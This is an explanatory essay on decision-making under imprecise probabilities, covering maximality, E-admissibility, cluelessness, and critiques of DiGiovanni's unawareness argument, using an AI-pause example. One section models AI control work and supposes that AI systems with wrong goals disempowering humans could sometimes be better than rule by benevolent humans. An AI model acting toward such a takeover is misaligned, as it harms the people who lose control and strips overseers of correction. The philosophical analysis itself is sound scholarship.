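The verdict also depends on how the harm from a pause that raised the risk compares with the benefit from one that lowered it. If the harm were less than about 0.82 times the benefit, supporting a pause would be better under every prior in the range. If it were more than about 1.86 times the benefit, opposing a pause would be better under every prior in the range. People who agree on the range could therefore still disagree about the pause because they judge the stakes differently. They could also reach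 the same verdict while assigning different probabilities.

The entry criticises maximality for considering only the ends of the range. Most of the range from 0.45 to 0.65 favours a pause, yet the verdict would be the same for a range from 0.01 to 0.99. The entry compares this to motivated reasoning, since anyone who wants to keep an option open needs only one plausible scenario in its favour. The verdict can also change abruptly. If the lower end of the range were 0.49, supporters and opponents of a pause would both be acting permissibly, but at 0.51 only supporters would be.

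### Where the two rules disagree

Now suppose that doing nothing has a value of −0.01, perhaps because a campaign group has to pay its staff anyway. E-admissibility then rules out doing nothing, because supporting a pause is better than doing nothing if the probability is at least 0.5, and opposing a pause is better if the probability is at most 0.5. Maximality still permits doing nothing, because supporting and opposing each do worse than −0.01 under some prior in the range.

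*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) criticizes maximality because it can permit an option that no prior in the set recommends. But E-admissibility has a drawback too, which is that its verdicts don't come from comparing options in pairs. It permits doing nothing when the only alternative is to support a pause, and also when the only alternative is to oppose one, but not when both alternatives are available.

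E-admissibility also fits poorly with caution about unknown odds. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of black is below 1/3, and the second only if it is above 1/3, so no single prior supports both. Mogensen thinks this kind of caution may be reasonable, and counts that in favour of maximality.

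Both rules can go wrong over a sequence of choices. For example, one bet wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet, offered straight afterwards, wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $5. But someone whose probabilities for the claim range from below 0.4 to above 0.6 may decline each bet when considering it separately, and so miss the $5. They can avoid this by choosing between complete plans, because taking both bets is better than declining both under every prior.

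A third rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Here that is doing nothing about the pause, at −0.01, compared with −0.1 for supporting a pause and −0.3 for opposing it. Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required. The paper concludes that maximality may not be the correct rule, but that no rival is clearly better, so we shouldn't rely on conclusions that conflict with it.

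### Two charities

Mogensen uses maximality to question some common advice about giving. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Someone who wants to do the most good should apparently buy nets.

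But saving lives may also increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. A larger population may produce more inventions and also do more damage to the environment. Any of these indirect effects could slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A tiny change in the chance of extinction could therefore matter far more than the children the nets save, and the evidence doesn't show whether the nets would raise or lower it.

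Mogensen infers that a reasonable set of priors includes at least one under which Make-A-Wish does more good. Under maximality, a person who cares only about doing the most good may then give to either charity. Mogensen can't prove that the set must be this wide, and admits that the argument relies largely on intuition. There is no accepted theory of how wide a set of priors should be given the evidence.

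### DiGiovanni's unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the argument to all strategies for improving the world as a whole. A later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets it out in three premises:

- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we have to expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of ourselves would assign it a higher expected value.
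- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no basis for such an expectation.
- Our understanding is in fact too coarse for any pair of actions.

Concern for the overall good therefore gives us no reason to choose any action over any other, including doing nothing. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

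DiGiovanni compares strategies by first listing the outcomes we have thought of, plus a catch-all for the rest. Even a listed outcome such as "AI systems with the wrong goals take over" covers very different futures. The systems might use everything within reach for some worthless purpose, or leave humans 1% of it. One prior might give these versions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might reverse them. DiGiovanni calculates each strategy's expected value under every such prior and, as maximality requires, calls one strategy better only if its value is higher under all of them. If neither is better and their values differ under at least one prior, the two are incomparable.

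DiGiovanni applies the method to work on *AI control*, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals. The model has four possible outcomes, three of which differ in whose values become permanent before civilisation spreads into space. Two rows in a table of illustrative figures differ only in how good a future under benevolent humans would be. The calculation for these rows is as follows.

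| Whose values last | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that disempower humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 or +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else (the catch-all) | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 0 | | **+0.0058 or −0.0122** |

Lowering the value of the benevolent human future from 2.0 to 0.2 turns the work from beneficial to harmful. The work makes an AI takeover less likely in both cases, but at 0.2 a takeover has better results than rule by benevolent humans. DiGiovanni thinks this is possible because humans might reflect less than AI systems before making their values permanent, or be less cooperative. The break-even value is 1.42, about twice the value of the AI future, because only half of the probability taken from an AI takeover goes to benevolent humans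 and most of the rest goes to the catch-all, which is worth 0 here.

Two other pairs of rows keep the values fixed and change the effects of the work, and the total changes sign in both. In one pair, the work makes an AI takeover more likely instead of less. In the other, the work still makes a takeover less likely, but mostly by making the catch-all more likely.

DiGiovanni says the figures are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, because we have no better grounds for narrower ranges. However, the model assumes for simplicity that the values of the four outcomes vary independently. With the table's other figures held fixed, the work is beneficial whenever the benevolent human future is worth more than twice the AI future plus 0.02. If the same facts would make both futures better or worse, someone might rule out the combination of 0.7 and 0.2 without knowing either value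 precisely. That wouldn't deal with the other two pairs, but it suggests evidence about how outcomes compare could be more useful than evidence about each one separately.

Finding a strategy that is better than doing nothing under every prior wouldn't settle the choice either, because, as DiGiovanni notes, it needn't be preferable to a strategy that is good under only some priors. Calling a strategy "no-regret" can make this easy to miss.

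### How wide should the range be?

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued for narrower ranges. In a 2021 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of priors includes one under which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. At about $4,500 per life, $100 spent on bed nets saves about 0.022 lives directly. If every reasonable prior put the figure for AI work above 0.022, maximality would favour AI work over the direct effect of the nets.

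DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. It might speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or contribute to an arms race that ends in war. If even one reasonable prior makes these effects large enough, the bottom of the range is below zero. The two sides therefore disagree about which priors to leave out, and neither has a formula for deciding that.

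A different reply is that if we have no idea whether the effects we haven't thought of are good or bad, perhaps we should assume they cancel out on average and judge a pause by the effects we can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of an effect isn't a reason to treat both directions as exactly balanced. Each newly discovered consideration should also change our view of those still undiscovered, which upsets any such balance. The considerations people have thought of may be unrepresentative too, because personal interests and chance conversations affect which ones occur to them.

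Mogensen takes an example from the philosopher James Joyce that shows what a sound cancelling argument needs. Someone draws a coin of unknown bias from an urn and tosses it. We know that for every coin with a given bias, the urn contains one with the opposite bias, so the probability of heads is exactly one half. That conclusion depends on knowing how the urn was filled, and nobody has comparable knowledge about the unlisted effects of an AI pause.

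Another objection is that good forecasters beat chance on complicated political questions, so our best guesses about altruistic strategies may also be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence for such guesses. But we can't check guesses about the very long run, and they may reflect our biases instead of the truth. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how to weigh these considerations.

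The argument can't apply to every choice, because nobody thinks unawareness prevents us from deciding what to eat. DiGiovanni says that ordinary choices involve mechanisms we understand and a long record of success, while attempts to improve the whole future have neither. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear how coarse our understanding must be before we can't make a best guess, and argues that an impartial preference is justified in at least some contrived cases. A government considering a pause may be somewhere between ordinary choices and attempts to improve the whole future. It might care mainly about the next few decades, a smaller problem than DiGiovanni's, but it has no record of similar decisions to learn from.

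### Tossing a coin between two bets

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays, and Elliott Thornley, who also proposed the shutdown agents described earlier, won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). In his essay, Thornley argues that even people with very wide sets of priors can rule out some options, because they can randomise.

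Suppose you have no idea whether some claim X is true. Your set of priors includes probabilities for X from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You have three options, plus a fourth that uses a fair coin flip.

| | Lives saved if X is true | Lives saved if X is false | Expected lives if X has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Bet against X | 0 | 100 | 100 − 100p |
| Sure option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
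| Toss a coin between the bets | 50 on average | 50 on average | 50 |

Betting on X is worse than the sure option if p is below 0.01, and betting against X is worse if p is above 0.99, so neither bet is better under every prior. With only the first three options, maximality therefore permits saving one life for certain, although one of the bets always has an expected value of at least 50. The coin toss has an expected value of 50 whatever p is, so it is better than the sure option under every prior. DiGiovanni's own standard therefore justifies preferring the coin toss to the sure option. This contradicts the conclusion that impartial altruists can never prefer one action to another.

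The general result requires finitely many options and a set of priors that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). Then, if an option isn't best under any prior in the set, some mixture of options has a higher expected value than it under every prior in the set. This is Pearce's lemma, with a set of priors in place of all possible beliefs. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the same options when mixtures are available.

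The result can fail if the set of priors isn't convex. Suppose the only priors are p = 0 and p = 1, and the sure option saves 60 lives instead of 1. Under each prior, one of the bets saves 100, so the sure option isn't best under either. But no mixture of the bets dominates it. To save more than 60 on average whether or not X is true, a mixture would have to choose each bet with probability above 0.6, which is impossible because the two probabilities sum to 1. Making the set convex adds the priors in between, including p = 0.5, under which each bet saves only 50 on average and the sure option is best.

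Convexity isn't always a natural assumption. Suppose two experts both consider two events independent, but one gives each event a probability of 0.1 and the other gives each 0.9. The average of their priors gives each event a probability of 0.5 but gives both events together a probability of 0.41, when independence would imply 0.25. Someone confident that the events are independent might accept both experts' priors as reasonable and reject the average.

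In the pause example, the range of priors from 0.45 to 0.65 is convex. Tossing a coin to choose between supporting and opposing a pause has an expected value of 0 throughout this range, so it is better than doing nothing, which has an expected value of -0.01. But this argument doesn't rule out either supporting or opposing a pause, because each is uniquely best under some prior in the range. If an unconstrained catch-all makes every option uniquely best under some prior, comparing the options with mixtures rules out none of them.

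### Which real options does this rule out?

Thornley argues that the result applies to many ordinary choices, such as giving $5 to Make-A-Wish. Thornley tests an option by comparing it with slight variants. Reflecting on your present evidence is unlikely to persuade you that giving $5 does more good than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. If you aren't persuaded, Thornley concludes, giving $5 isn't best under any prior in your set, and some mixture dominates it.

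A commenter pointed out that this test shows only that $5 isn't better than both its neighbours, while the result requires $5 to be strictly worse than some alternative under every prior. If one cent makes no difference, the three donations may tie. The problem remains even if every cent matters. Suppose a donation's value is proportional to its size, and donations are beneficial under some priors and harmful under others. A coin toss between $4.99 and $5.01 then has exactly the same expected value as $5 under every prior, and no other mixture does better than $5 under all of them. In the example with X, the coin toss is better because each bet is far better than the sure option when it pays off, which isn't true of small changes to a donation.

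Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges and a contributor to DiGiovanni's argument, doubts that people can identify the options that are best under some prior. Real policies can vary in so many ways that this test might seem to rule out all of them. Thornley replies that if there are finitely many options, each prior must make at least one of them best. Extreme options are the easiest to find, because someone who gives away all their money can't give more. But Thornley concedes that even these may fail the test if we count giving everything a millisecond earlier or later as separate options. Human limitations would then make choosing a dominated option unavoidable and forgivable.

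Clifton's main objection is that being best under one prior is only weak support for choosing an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one prior but terrible under another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support outweigh other moral considerations. Thornley agrees that an option can be wrong on impartial grounds and still be permissible overall, just as many people think it permissible not to push one person in front of a trolley to save five.

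### Is it reasonable to prefer the coin toss?

Clifton also doubts that anyone has to prefer a mixture when they don't prefer either of its parts. If the coin lands heads, you have to bet on X, which you no longer have any reason to prefer to saving one life for certain. You would prefer to toss the coin even though you knew you would lose that preference however it landed. The limited release raised a similar worry, but someone with one prior could avoid it by choosing a single rule that did better. With a wide set of priors, no single option does better than the sure one under all of them.

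Thornley admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that rejecting it means giving up one of the principles behind the argument. One of these is that if an option has a higher expected value than another under every prior in your set, you can expect your idealised self to rank it higher. Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under some prior, since no other option or mixture of options can dominate it. In the example, that means choosing one of the two bets rather than tossing a coin between them. A mixture is never uniquely best under a prior, because at least one of its parts must do at least as well.

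One suggestion for avoiding the preference is to add priors under which X is almost certain to be true if the coin lands tails and false if it lands heads. Following the coin would nearly always lose under these priors, so its expected value would no longer be 50 under every prior and it would no longer dominate. Thornley replies that no amount of reflection could persuade anyone that an ordinary coin is linked to X in this way. The extra priors would have to be added to produce the desired choices rather than to describe what someone might reasonably believe.

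Another commenter questioned whether a mixture counts against an option if nobody has thought of it. Thornley compares this to remembering that you once found a third option better than B but not better than A, but forgetting what it was. Choosing B over A would still seem wrong. The commenter shared that intuition but wasn't sure that an option nobody can choose should count against another.

The practical advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value under the probabilities you would state if forced to give exact numbers. Thornley originally said that this takes us "almost back to where we began", with ordinary expected-value reasoning, but accepted after a commenter objected that this may have been an overstatement. People with one prior have to use it consistently, whereas people with a set of priors may choose any prior in it, and perhaps a different one next time. Under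 this rule, one adviser could support a pause and another could oppose it without either making a mistake.

The judges, who also included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposes replacing maximality's all-or-nothing preferences with degrees of preference. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from very slightly below zero to a million. Under maximality, the action isn't preferred to doing nothing, but slight evidence that raised the lower end just above zero would make it compulsory.

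One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the original pause example, supporting a pause has a range from −0.1 to 0.3 and opposing it has a range from −0.3 to 0.1. The midpoints are 0.1 and −0.1 and each half-width is 0.2, so the formula favours supporting a pause to degree 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Unlike maximality, the formula takes into account that most of the range favours a pause.

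Clifton thinks the ends of real ranges are too vague for this to help much. If the probability that a pause lowers existential risk could be as low as 0.3 instead of 0.45, the midpoint for supporting a pause falls to −0.05 and the formula favours opposing it. The outcome therefore depends on the lower end of the range, which is the figure people find hardest to defend.

The formula can also give a different result when the same background consequences are added to both options. In an example from the discussion, the set has four extreme priors.

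| | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 | Prior 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The formula favours A without the background and B with it, although the difference between them under each prior is the same. Clifton considers this a serious defect in a measure of which option is better. Vinding replies that the comparison concerns total outcomes, so the background may legitimately matter. But for a pause, the background includes everything else that might happen in the world, and analysts would have to decide how much of it to include before applying the formula. Maximality doesn't have this problem, because it compares the options under one prior at a time and the background cancels out.

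### Leaving out consequences nobody can assess

A different response, called *bracketing*, is to base decisions only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. The other essay that shared second prize defends a version in which we first judge whether each person would be better or worse off under an option, then set aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear and combine the remaining verdicts. If a pause would clearly harm some identifiable workers and its effect on everyone else were unclear, this version would count against the pause.

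Mogensen found the essay's case strong but questioned how it identifies people who don't yet exist. Suppose we name whoever would have a particular level of well-being if we chose one option. Choosing the other option might then be certain to make that person worse off, even though we don't know who they are. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to this version of bracketing but doubts it would give much guidance. Donating bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we can't leave all of them out of the comparison, and we still don't know how to weigh their interests against each other.
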